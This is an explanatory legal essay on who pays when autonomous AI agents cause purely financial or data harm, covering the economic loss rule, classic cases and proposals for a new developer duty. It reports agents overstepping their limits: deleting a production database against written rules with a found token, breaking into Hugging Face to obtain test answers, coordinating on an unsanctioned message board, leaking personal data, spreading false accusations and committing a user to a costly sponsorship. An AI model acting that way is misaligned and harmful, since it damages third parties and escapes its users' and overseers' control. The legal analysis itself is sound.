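# Liability for purely economic and informational harm caused by autonomous AI agents

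## What purely economic and informational harm is, and how AI agents cause it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as sending messages, trading or changing files, with little step-by-step human direction. Agents can lose people's money, destroy or leak their data, or spread falsehoods about them without injuring anyone or damaging physical property. In many legal systems, it is much harder to get compensation for carelessness that causes only financial loss than for carelessness that causes injury or property damage, so some of these victims may have no one they can successfully sue. Lawyers disagree about how large this gap in liability is and whether courts, legislatures, regulators or insurers should close it.

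### Tort, contract and the main kinds of liability

Tort law decides when one person must pay for harm to another outside any agreement between them. The person who sues is the claimant, the person sued is the defendant, and the money awarded is damages. Tort duties don't depend on a promise, so a driver owes care to pedestrians he has never met. Contract law enforces promises. A haulier who promises delivery on Tuesday generally owes it only to the customer who hired him. The two can also agree in advance to cap damages or exclude some kinds of loss.

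In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern most frontier AI development as long as there is little advance regulation, and calls tort law society's "most general legal mechanism for governing serious risks of physical injury". That description is hard to apply to purely economic and informational harm, because an agent that empties a database causes no physical injury.

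The most common tort claim is negligence. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards that particular claimant), that the defendant failed to take that care, and that this failure caused harm of a kind the law compensates. The parties rarely dispute duty after a road accident, but when the claimant has lost only money, the claim often fails because the defendant owed no duty, however careless they were.

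Under strict liability, a claimant must prove the harm and its cause, but the defendant can be liable even if it was careful. Many countries apply a version of this rule to manufacturers of defective products. These regimes mostly cover injury and property damage, so removing the need to prove carelessness does not by itself help someone who has only lost money.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else committed. Typically, an employer is liable for an employee's wrong. A delivery company, for example, is liable when its driver carelessly knocks someone down while making deliveries, even if it chose and trained the driver well. An AI agent can't take the employee's place in this rule, because the employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and software is not a legal person, so it cannot commit one.

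Fraud and many market-manipulation claims cover purely financial losses, but they require scienter, a guilty state of mind (intent, knowledge or, in some laws, recklessness). When an AI agent causes the loss, the claimant may struggle to find any human who had that state of mind.

### Losing money and nothing else

Pure economic loss is a loss of money that does not result from injury to the claimant's body or damage to the claimant's property. If a cyclist breaks a wrist and misses a month's wages, the injury caused the lost wages, so a court adds them to the claim as consequential loss.

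A cut power cable can cause both kinds of loss in one night. In June 1969, contractors digging up a road in Birmingham hit the cable that supplied a steel factory a quarter of a mile away, and the power stayed off for 14 hours. The Court of Appeal described the losses in *Spartan Steel and Alloys Ltd. v Martin & Co (Contractors) Ltd* (1972). The factory poured a half-finished batch of metal out of its furnace to stop it from solidifying there, which reduced the metal's value by £368. The factory also lost the £400 profit it would have made on that batch, and a further £1,767 profit on four more batches it could have run during the power cut.

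The contractors admitted that they had been careless and disputed only how much they owed. The court awarded the £368 because the metal was the factory's property and had been damaged, and the £400 because the factory lost that profit along with the metal. It refused the £1,767 because the four missing batches had never existed, so their loss involved no damage to the factory's property.

The same shovel caused all three losses, and foreseeability does not distinguish them. Lord Justice Edmund Davies, who dissented, observed that the £1,767 was no less direct and foreseeable a consequence than the £400. The distinction is whether a loss was tied to damage to the claimant's own property, and Lord Denning, who gave the leading judgment, called that line a matter of policy.

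Under the economic loss rule, which exists in several versions, a person who suffers pure economic loss through someone else's carelessness usually has no claim in tort. The rule does not bar contract claims or protect a person who causes the loss by deliberate fraud.

### Why data fits badly into property

Informational harm occurs when data is lost, altered or exposed, or when false information is spread about a person or firm. It only partly overlaps with pure economic loss. A shop that loses its customer records will suffer mostly financial harm, but a patient whose medical history leaks may have a serious grievance without losing any money.

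Property law developed around things that only one person can hold at a time, such as a paper ledger, which its owner no longer has once it is stolen. If someone copies a database, the owner still has the data and loses only its secrecy. Deletion looks more like destruction, but the disk still works and only the data stored on it has changed. The disk also usually belongs to a cloud company rather than to the firm whose records were on it, so the firm would have to claim for property damage when the only physical object involved is undamaged and belongs to someone else. Other bodies of law give partial protection (copyright for some compilations, confidentiality for secrets, data-protection law for facts about people), but they don't turn a customer list into the equivalent of physical property.

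This classification greatly affects how much a claimant can recover. If a court treats deleted files as damaged property, the claimant can also recover for business lost while the files were missing, as consequential loss like the £400. If it does not, the whole claim is for pure economic loss, like the £1,767.

### The chain behind an agent, and where the contracts stop

With an ordinary chatbot, a human takes the last step. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) contrasts a user who asks for a draft email, reads it and decides whether to send it with a user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference. The agent may search several airlines, enter the payment details and complete the purchase with no further input. It may therefore cause harm through steps that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee.

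Yao's first example, taken from press reporting, is a man who asked an agent to find him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the approach to Davos, but an instruction as broad as his can be read as either authorising the sponsorship or not.

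Several businesses usually contribute to an action of this sort. A data supplier provides training material. The developer trains the model. An application builder turns the model into a product, writes its standing instructions, and chooses which tools it can use and when it stops for confirmation. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work and gives it passwords, accounts and spending limits. The user, often the deployer's employee or customer, makes the request. One company may fill several of these roles.

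*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary rather than a legal authority, gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to deal with a customer's complaint, expecting a draft reply. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing mail, and the application builder has set it to send without confirmation, so the agent sends out private information. The employee's request was harmless, and no single setting explains the leak.

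Each party in this chain usually has contracts only with its immediate neighbours. The developer contracts with its data suppliers and the application builder, the builder with the deployer, and the deployer with its own customers. A deployer that buys a finished product may therefore have no agreement with the developer whose model runs inside it. Parties that do have a contract can bargain over who bears which loss, and software companies' standard terms commonly cap their liability. A third-party victim has no contract with the developer or the deployer, so any claim against them has to be in tort.

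### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database those firms depended on in about nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It dealt with this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.

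Nobody had asked for a deletion, and the project's written rules forbade destructive commands unless the user requested them. The agent used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and, by Crane's account, did not know it could also delete data. The deletion also erased the backups, which were stored in the same volume, and the newest usable copy was three months old.

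On Saturday morning, renters turned up to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

In a message of 27 April, reproduced by Tom's Hardware, Crane announced that the data had been recovered. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer has all of it again. The recovery matters for any legal claim because by Monday the lasting loss was a weekend of disrupted trade and emergency labour, which made it harder to rely on the argument that deleted data counts as damaged property.

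The two companies disagree about the cause. Crane blames Cursor for guardrails that failed, and Railway for accepting an irreversible deletion without confirmation and for issuing tokens that nobody could restrict. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. He adds that Railway now holds every deletion for 48 hours so customers can undo it. Both could be right, because a stricter token, a confirmation step, a separate backup or a more reliable agent would each have prevented most of the harm, and different companies controlled them.

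A rental firm has a contract only with PocketOS and can bring a claim against it within the limits of that agreement. To recover from Cursor, Railway or Anthropic, the firm would need to sue in tort for lost bookings, even though none of its own property was damaged. The firm's customers are one step further removed from those companies.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The company did not yet know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models behind the system were its own. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability internally, and they had entered Hugging Face's systems to get the test answers.

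Fortune (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and counts about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, which is why published accounts give two different durations.

The number of agents also depends on what one counts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarises work by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, though some of them may not have joined the break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges coordinated action by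 hundreds of agents.

Hugging Face disclosed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets. The rest of its loss was the work of rebuilding the compromised machines, replacing credentials, hiring outside forensic specialists and advising users to change their access tokens. The company put no figure on any of this. OpenAI later added that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and had only read data in two of them.

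This chain is much shorter than the one at PocketOS. OpenAI both trained the models and put them to work, so it is clear which company to pursue. The kind of loss makes a claim difficult, because the agents copied information but left the hardware running, and most of the expense went on making sure that working computers were safe to use again. A Hugging Face user who spent an afternoon replacing tokens has even less loss to show.

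### Failures under test

Both incidents involve data that an agent deleted or copied. There is also experimental evidence of agents leaking personal details and making false statements. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up agents running on Claude Opus and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, with their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The team wanted to show that certain failures can happen, for which one example is enough. They did not try to measure how often the failures happen, and the results are weak evidence of the rate in ordinary business, where fewer people are trying to cause them.

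In one trial, the researchers planted a social security number, a bank account number and medical details in the emails of an agent's owner. The agent refused a stranger's request for the social security number, but when the stranger asked for the email itself, the agent disclosed everything unredacted. Shapira and colleagues leave open whether responsibility lies with the person who asked or with whoever built an agent without adequate safeguards.

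Another trial, run after the two weeks had ended, came close to defamation. A researcher posing as the owner falsely told an agent that a named man was planning to harm the owner and all Jews, and instructed it to spread the warning as widely as it could. The agent emailed its whole contact list, and worried replies arrived within minutes. Yao describes a February 2026 incident that involved no such prompt. A software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal "hit piece" about him after he rejected its code. The agent's operator had reportedly not read the post before it appeared.

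### Five cases

Five invented cases are easier to use for comparing countries' laws than real incidents, which come with disputed facts and unpublished contracts. The sums are in whatever currency the court uses, and none of the cases involves injury to a person or damage to a physical object.

- **Case A.** A logistics firm's agent botches the bookings for a consignment of goods. The goods arrive intact but weeks late, and the shop that was waiting for them loses 200,000 in sales. The shop's supplier had hired the logistics firm, so the shop is a third party.

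- **Case B.** A company tells its sales agent to raise revenue. The agent invents facts about the product, and a buyer who believes them loses 50,000. No human at the company knew of the inventions. The buyer does have a contract with the deployer, but the deployer then goes bankrupt, and the buyer has no contract with the developer.

- **Case C.** A trading agent places large orders and cancels them before anyone can fill them. Other traders take the orders for real demand and the price moves. An investor who deals at the distorted price loses 30,000. Nobody at the deployer meant to move the price, and the investor has never had dealings with the deployer or the developer.

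- **Case D.** An agent enters a company's servers without permission, copies some files and deletes others. Investigating the intrusion and restoring the files costs the company 400,000. Every machine works exactly as it did before. The company has no contract with the deployer or the developer, and no human told the agent to break in.

- **Case E.** An agent publishes a report that a firm is under official investigation. The report is false, no human checked it, and customers leave. The firm is a third party. This case carries no sum, because the firm can count the customers who left but will have trouble proving how many of them left because of the report.

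## The case for keeping the present limits

Defenders of the economic loss rule usually start with how widely the financial losses from one mistake can spread. A careless error in a company's accounts can cost money to anyone who lends to the company, and then to those lenders' own creditors, whereas a careless driver can hurt only the people near the car.

### Liability without a limit

Cardozo (1931) gave the best-known statement of this worry in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, a decision of New York's highest court. The defendants were accountants who had audited Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer that depended on loans. They supplied 32 certified copies of its balance sheet. They knew that Stern would show the copies to banks and other creditors, but not which ones.

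The balance sheet gave Stern, the importer, a net worth of about $1.07 million, although the company was insolvent. One of its employees had added $706,843 of invented sales to the ledger. The 17 invoices behind that figure had no shipping numbers or customers' order numbers, and a jury could have found that the auditors never looked at them. Ultramares, a finance company, refused to lend to Stern without a certified balance sheet. It received one of the 32 copies and made a series of loans. Stern went bankrupt in January 1925.

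A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 for the accountants' negligence, but the court refused to let the award stand. Cardozo wrote that if everyone who later relied on an audit could sue over an overlooked forgery, accountants would face "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". They were liable for an honest blunder only to the client who had hired them, and he thought only a legislature should make so large a change to that rule. The court did grant Ultramares a new trial on its fraud claim, because a jury might decide that the accountants had vouched for something they had not checked.

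The same court had earlier held public weighers liable to a buyer of beans who overpaid because they had certified the wrong weight. The seller had asked them to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy, so they knew exactly who would rely on the certificate and for which purchase. Cardozo therefore objected to an open-ended class of claimants, not to compensating lost money as such.

That makes his reasoning a poor fit for the other famous American case. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Robins Dry Dock & Repair Co. v. Flint* (1927) involved a single group of claimants and a loss that lasted two weeks. The claimants had chartered the steamship Bjornefjord for a period while its owners kept possession. Under the charter, the ship went into dock every six months, and the charterers paid no hire until it was ready again. A dry dock carelessly damaged the ship, so the charterers could not use it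 from 1 to 15 August 1917. The dry dock settled with the owners. The charterers sued for their own loss and won in two courts before the Supreme Court ruled against them.

Justice Holmes reasoned that the damaged propeller belonged to the owners, so the dry dock had wronged only them. The charterers had lost money only through their contract with the owners, which the dry dock did not know about when it damaged the propeller. "The law does not spread its protection so far", he wrote, in a passage that the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, calls the most quoted in the opinion. Courts still rely on the decision. The law firm Liskow & Lewis, in *Corporate Protection Pipeline* (2023), reports that a federal court in Louisiana applied *Robins* that October to reject claims for delayed oil production after a vessel capsized.

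The Supreme Court could have compensated the charterers without exposing the dry dock to an unlimited number of claims. The usual defence of the result is that a clear rule is worth having even if it produces harsh outcomes in some cases. If judges had to decide each time whether a group of claimants was small enough to compensate, neither businesses nor their insurers would know in advance what a mistake might cost them.

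AI models increase potential liability because one model can run inside thousands of businesses and make the same error in all of them. If a flaw cost 10,000 businesses 20,000 each, the losses would total 200 million. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's prediction that full liability for everything their systems produce "would probably bankrupt" AI providers. A rule limited to careless mistakes would impose far less liability than the one Cowen describes, which covers all outputs and all their consequences.

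The same arithmetic can support liability. One repair by the developer might prevent all 10,000 losses, while a lawsuit may cost a business that has lost 20,000 more than it could win. A class of victims can also be large without being indeterminate. A deployer often has a customer list and a log of what its agent did, whereas the accountants had no record of who would see the 32 copies. These records are less useful for identifying more distant victims, such as the customers of a customer, so Cardozo's worry remains serious for them.

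### Leaving money risks to contract

The charterers of the Bjornefjord could have protected themselves before the ship went into dock. Their contract already excused them from paying hire during that time, and they could have asked the owners, at a price, to compensate them for delays as well. Gómez and Ruiz (2002) review the economic explanations of the rule, including the ideas that businesses should channel losses through contracts and that the person who suffers a financial loss can often insure against it most cheaply.

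Case A shows why this appeals to economists. The shop knows how much a late delivery would cost it, and the logistics firm does not. The shop can hold more stock, buy insurance or pay its supplier extra for a guaranteed date, and the supplier can then demand a matching guarantee from the logistics firm. If the logistics firm had agreed to charge the supplier less in return for a cap on damages, letting the shop sue it in tort for the full loss would take away the protection it had lowered its price to get.

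This only helps people who have a contract with someone in the chain. The buyer in Case B had a contract with the deployer, but the deployer is now bankrupt. The victims in Cases C, D and E had nobody to bargain with. They could have bought insurance, but that would not have given the developer or the deployer any reason to be more careful.

Parties within the chain of contracts often do little bargaining either. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's general terms of use excluded liability for lost profits and lost data, and capped other liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Contracts between AI vendors and businesses also commonly contain caps, sometimes as low as one month's fees, and some require the customer to defend the vendor against claims by third parties.

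A low cap partly reflects a low price. A company that charges $20 a month can't afford to insure every use a customer might make of its model. But caps also affect which company has a reason to fix a problem. Suppose a deployer pays a customer $50,000 for an agent's error, and its contract with the developer limits the developer's liability to $2,000. The deployer bears the other $48,000, even if the developer could have prevented the error far more cheaply.

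Software companies have long been hard to sue. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, calls this protection a "liability wall". It credits software with driving American growth for at least two decades and warns that tort liability could halt that growth. This is a reason to be cautious about any change, but growth figures alone can't show how much money software's customers lost during those decades, or whether modest liability would have slowed the industry.

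### When one firm's loss is another's gain

In 1982 William Bishop explained the rule in economic terms that don't depend on the number of claimants or on their contracts. When a business loses sales, its customers often buy the same thing elsewhere, so most of its loss is a transfer to its rivals. A car wrecked by a careless driver, by contrast, leaves one car fewer in the world.

A later New York case, *532 Madison Avenue Gourmet Foods v. Finlandia Center* (2001), fits this pattern. A building collapse closed a Manhattan street, and a delicatessen with no physical damage sued for lost business. New York's highest court rejected the claim. The delicatessen's loss was real, but its usual customers presumably bought lunch at other restaurants instead.

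Bishop concluded that if careless firms had to pay for the whole of a private loss, they would spend too much on avoiding it or give up useful activities, because the loss to society is much smaller. Suppose the shop in Case A would have made 60,000 profit on its missing goods, and rivals with spare stock make 50,000 by serving its customers. Society has lost about 10,000, plus the customers' time and trouble. A logistics firm that faced a claim for 60,000 would have a reason to buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

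Rizzo (1982), in *The Economic Loss Problem*, complained that Bishop had qualified his points so heavily that his claims were unclear, and that Bishop had not separated what the law should be from what explains the law as it is. The more damaging reply to Bishop is that many financial losses are not transfers. In the Canadian case *Canadian National Railway v. Norsk Pacific Steamship* (1992), a barge damaged a bridge that a railway used but did not own, so the railway had to reroute its trains. This took extra fuel and labour, which no rival gained. A divided Supreme Court of Canada let the railway recover its loss, and defenders of the rule have treated the case as a rare exception.

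Losses that bring no matching gain to anyone else may be more common with AI agents. Case C fits Bishop's argument best, since whoever took the other side of the investor's trade gained roughly what the investor lost. Much of the loss in Case E fits too, if the customers who left went to equally good firms. But in Case D the company spent its 400,000 on investigating the intrusion and restoring files, and nobody else made a matching gain. Most of Hugging Face's known loss after the July 2026 intrusion was of this kind. When agents break into systems or delete data, the clean-up is often the main cost, and Bishop's argument does not justify leaving that cost with the victim.

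A transfer can also be worth preventing. A thief gains what the owner loses, but owners then buy locks and thieves buy tools, and that spending is pure waste. So is the extra effort the buyer in Case B will have to put into checking every future sales claim.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

These arguments all predate AI, but other writers defend existing law by arguing that AI agents are less unusual than they look. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) asks which rules would give companies the right incentives to invest in safety, and concludes that agents mostly resemble ordinary products. He repeated the argument for a wider audience that December in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*.

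Developers choose the training data, the design and the safeguards, and they can spread the cost of precautions through their prices. Herbosch therefore regards them as usually the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. He makes an exception for users who understand a tool's limits and rely on it anyway, such as a doctor who knows its error rate. If developers had to pay for such misuse, they might withhold imperfect but useful tools. Early AI products also bring benefits to society that their makers can't charge for, and Herbosch thinks this may justify leaving some of the risk with the public.

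He finds much of what courts need in existing doctrine. Under the Learned Hand test, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. If a confirmation step would cost 10,000 and remove a one-in-twenty chance of the 400,000 loss in Case D, it would prevent an expected harm of 20,000, so leaving it out is careless.

Herbosch borrows from medical malpractice law to deal with doubtful causation. When nobody can tell whether proper treatment would have saved a patient, some courts award damages for the lost chance. If better safeguards would have had a 30 per cent chance of preventing the intrusion in Case D, the company would receive 120,000.

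Herbosch does want some changes. American courts would probably treat most harmful AI outputs as design defects, for which the usual test resembles negligence. He would instead treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer strictly liable. He also admits that victims will struggle to prove what went wrong inside a complex system, and that unless they get some help with proof, they will bear the losses themselves and developers will have less reason to prevent harm.

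Most of this concerns carelessness and causation, but purely financial claims usually fail earlier, on the duty of care. The December article does not discuss the economic loss rule, and a stricter test for training data would do little to help someone who has lost only money. Herbosch notes that writers on AI liability concentrate on physical harm even though it arises in only a small share of AI's uses. He therefore makes a good case against a wholly new system of AI law but leaves open whether the present limits on financial claims are right.

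*The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for treating humans and machines alike. A company could not escape liability by blaming its AI, and it would face no extra liability for having used one. *A guide to crafting a liability regime*, from a16z, an investment firm with a financial interest in AI start-ups, likewise calls existing liability law general-purpose and flexible, and warns that start-ups can't afford the audits and assessments that new regulation would bring. The argument for equal treatment is strong in Case A. If a human clerk had botched the bookings, the shop would usually have had no negligence claim against the logistics firm, and it is hard to see why it should have one because software made the mistake instead.

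### Why Logue confines no-fault liability to physical harm

Some people who favour much stricter liability for AI would still treat financial loss differently. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Logue proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, whether or not anyone was careless. A federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation would make the payments and replace ordinary lawsuits. Logue would not extend the proposal to AI that gives financial or legal advice.

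His case for no-fault liability rests on three conditions:

- The AI company must be the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and that will respond to the threat of paying for it.
- Consumers must be unlikely to protect themselves. One reason is biased judgement. Another is what Logue and Hanson (1990), in *The First-Party Insurance Externality*, identified as a flaw in people's own insurance: a health insurer doesn't charge more to someone who uses a riskier product, so the customer saves nothing by choosing a safer one.
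- The risk that remains after reasonable precautions must be one that an insurer can spread. Injuries that strike different people at different times meet this test.

Logue argues that financial AI fails the last condition. Even excellent investment advice loses money when the whole market falls, and it does so for everyone at once. No-fault liability would make the adviser insure clients against market losses. He would instead rely on a heightened duty of care, a duty of loyalty to the client, and strict liability when an AI fails to carry out an instruction properly. An agent that buys 1,000 shares when the client asked for 100 would be an example of such a failure.

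This argument is convincing for investment losses, but most of the five cases involve little market risk. A mistaken booking or an intrusion is a failure of the agent, and it would be just as costly in a rising market. Logue's strict liability for failures of execution could cover some of these mistakes, but duties of loyalty and care towards clients do little for a stranger like the shop in Case A. Shared models also complicate his distinction. If one flaw makes thousands of agents fail in the same week, insurers may find those losses as hard to spread as losses from a market crash.

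Others doubt that no-fault liability is worth its cost even for injuries. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that victims often have health insurance already, so if companies must insure the same injuries, consumers pay for cover twice, the second time through higher prices. The same objection would apply to businesses that already insure against interruptions or cyberattacks.

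### Liability in place of regulation

In autumn 2026 the Trump administration made existing liability law central to its answer to AI risk. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Bessent had already accused AI companies of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He also held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion.

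David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser until March, made a similar argument. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the two companies to stop asking for a government approval process that would replace product liability. In his view, liability and market pressure already discipline them.

Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several cases against AI companies, also expects existing consumer-protection and product-liability law to play a large part in holding them liable, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). But the lawsuits against OpenAI that Axios describes mostly allege deaths and mental distress, so they are weak evidence of how a claim for lost money would fare.

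For purely financial harm, the economic loss rule makes existing law much narrower than Bessent's principle. It is also unsettled whether a model is a product. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, says courts are unsure whether state product-liability laws apply to developers, who argue that they don't. Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that some legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product-liability laws are strong enough, and that there are few precedents on how to divide responsibility between developers and users.

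Lawsuits and regulation can also be used together. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause and objects only to using this as an argument against regulating them.

The administration's position is weakest where an agent does something that would be a crime for a person. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no human told the agent to break in. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, on such acts: "And yet no one could be liable under current law." His prediction is uncertain because there are so few precedents, but if he is right, treating humans and machines alike would require new law. The economic loss rule would not protect a person who broke into the servers in Case D on purpose, but when an agent does it, there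 may be no human wrongdoer to sue. Ramakrishnan wants courts to close this gap by widening the duty of care to cover economic harm when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

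## The case for a new duty or stricter liability on developers

In a 2026 article, Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes the fullest argument that existing law leaves a gap. He defends negligence as the best general basis for AI liability and would keep the usual limits on claims for carelessly caused financial loss. But he objects that, under those limits, a developer pays nothing when it carelessly releases an agent that behaves like a swindler.

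### The fraud bot and the parrot

In his main example, a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent does so by cheating a stranger out of money. The developer was careless in building and releasing the agent. A human who behaved like the agent would be liable for fraud, but the user asked for nothing improper and the developer did not mean to deceive anyone. The stranger is left with a negligence claim against the developer, which fails because the developer owed the stranger no duty of care under the rule in *Ultramares*.

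Ramakrishnan calls this the "remedial black-hole problem," meaning that the law offers no claim where almost everyone would think there should be one. He imagines a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and makes intelligent-sounding remarks about the markets, and a listener buys shares because of them and loses money. The trader owes the listener nothing, even if he could have foreseen all of this. American negligence law does not distinguish the fraud bot from the parrot, because in both cases someone carelessly lost control of a thing that talks, and a listener lost only money.

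The problem also extends to non-financial harm. If a shop's AI security agent locks an innocent customer inside because its developer never tested it properly, the customer has no negligence claim against the developer, since most courts recognize false imprisonment only when it is deliberate.

### A duty modelled on deliberate wrongs

Ramakrishnan rejects the simplest fix, a general duty to take care not to cause financial loss, as far too broad. He also rejects a general duty to take care not to help others commit fraud. Under that duty, a programmer who teaches a teenager to code could routinely be sued if the teenager later turns to online fraud.

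He proposes instead that developers owe a duty to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort (a civil wrong committed on purpose, such as deceit) if a comparable human did it. Liability would still depend on carelessness, so a developer that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing, even if its agent did something that would be theft if a human did it.

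Other companies in the chain might owe narrower duties. For example, a commercial testing firm that hardly looked for fraudulent tendencies could be liable for gross negligence, while non-profit safety testers might need complete immunity.

One of Ramakrishnan's examples closely resembles Case D. An agent repeatedly gets into a company's database and damages nothing, but the company spends heavily on investigating and protecting itself. He thinks the company has no claim under current tort law. A court that wanted to help would have to borrow from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, to define what the developer should have guarded against. He also sees a compelling case for a duty covering agents that publish private information, although the existing privacy tort requires at least recklessness and the new duty could be expensive for developers. He is more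 tentative about a customer-service agent that makes an offer its deployer never approved.

### Four grounds for the duty

Many developers have told governments that they will guard against models that behave this way. Ramakrishnan first proposes holding them to these commitments by extending estoppel, the doctrine that can stop people from going back on what they have represented to others. He concedes that a victim will rarely have relied on the commitments, but argues that governments probably held back from regulating partly because of them. Even if a court accepts that, the argument does not help victims of a developer that made no such commitment.

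He points out that courts have created new torts before, such as invasion of privacy and intentional infliction of emotional distress, when the law fell behind ordinary ideas of right and wrong. He thinks a large majority of people would agree that developers have a strong moral duty here, but he has no survey to support this prediction.

His third ground is dependence. Courts have been more willing to protect purely financial interests when one party is heavily dependent on the other, and someone dealing with a persuasive agent depends on the care its developer took. This ground fits the deceived buyer in Case B, but it fits Case D less well because the company whose servers the agent entered had not relied on anything it was told.

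The last ground covers both cases. The developer made the agent and its tendencies, whereas the programming teacher only helped a person who already had a will of his own. Ramakrishnan thinks this close connection gives the developer a special responsibility for what the agent does.

He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), decided by the same New York court as *Ultramares*. An investment bank's employee had defrauded an outsider, and the court allowed the victim to sue the bank for negligent supervision. The dissent objected that this was textbook pure economic loss and the usual rule should have barred the claim. The majority stressed that the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behaviour, that he was a particular risk.

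That reasoning is narrower than Ramakrishnan needs. The bank allegedly had warning signs about one man. A developer usually knows only that advanced models have deceived people in some tests, which is more like knowing that some bank employees steal. The analogy would be much closer if the developer's own tests had caught this particular model inventing facts about products. The bank's employee had also committed fraud, which an AI agent legally can't do. *Moore* therefore makes the new duty easier to defend in New York, but a court could follow it and still reject the duty.

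### Reaching the jury after a malfunction

Even if the developer owes a duty, the claimant still has to prove that it was careless, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. American judges can end a case before it reaches the jury if the claimant has no evidence on an essential point. Under Ramakrishnan's second proposal, a claimant who shows that a model clearly malfunctioned would get past that stage without any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could infer carelessness from the malfunction but would not have to.

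Negligence law already allows a similar inference for accidents that ordinarily happen only when someone has been careless, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Many states also let a product's obvious malfunction count as evidence of a defect. For AI, Ramakrishnan suggests that a malfunction could mean either behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful in a human, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. A stronger version of the rule would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

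He is particularly concerned about expert witnesses. Many outside specialists used to work for AI companies and may still own shares in them, while independent testing groups rely on the companies for access to models. A victim may struggle to find anyone both qualified and willing to testify. Even if the buyer in Case B found such a witness, the fees could use up much of a 50,000 claim.

Product-liability law could help with proof too, and Ramakrishnan thinks courts may be right to extend it to AI. But it generally applies only to things a company has sold or distributed, so it might not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were running in OpenAI's internal tests. Negligence also covers internal use, which is one of his main reasons for preferring it.

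### Honest mistakes and dishonest ones

The proposed duty would not help the shop in Case A. A human clerk who botched a booking would not have committed a deliberate wrong, so the same mistake by an agent would not trigger the duty.

Ramakrishnan does suggest an additional or alternative duty not to cause financial or emotional injury by releasing a model that violates clear safety expectations. "Safety expectations" probably has to mean something narrower than an expectation of competence. If the shop argued that everyone expects a booking agent to book correctly, and courts accepted that, almost any costly error would count as a violation, and developers would face something close to the general duty that he rejects.

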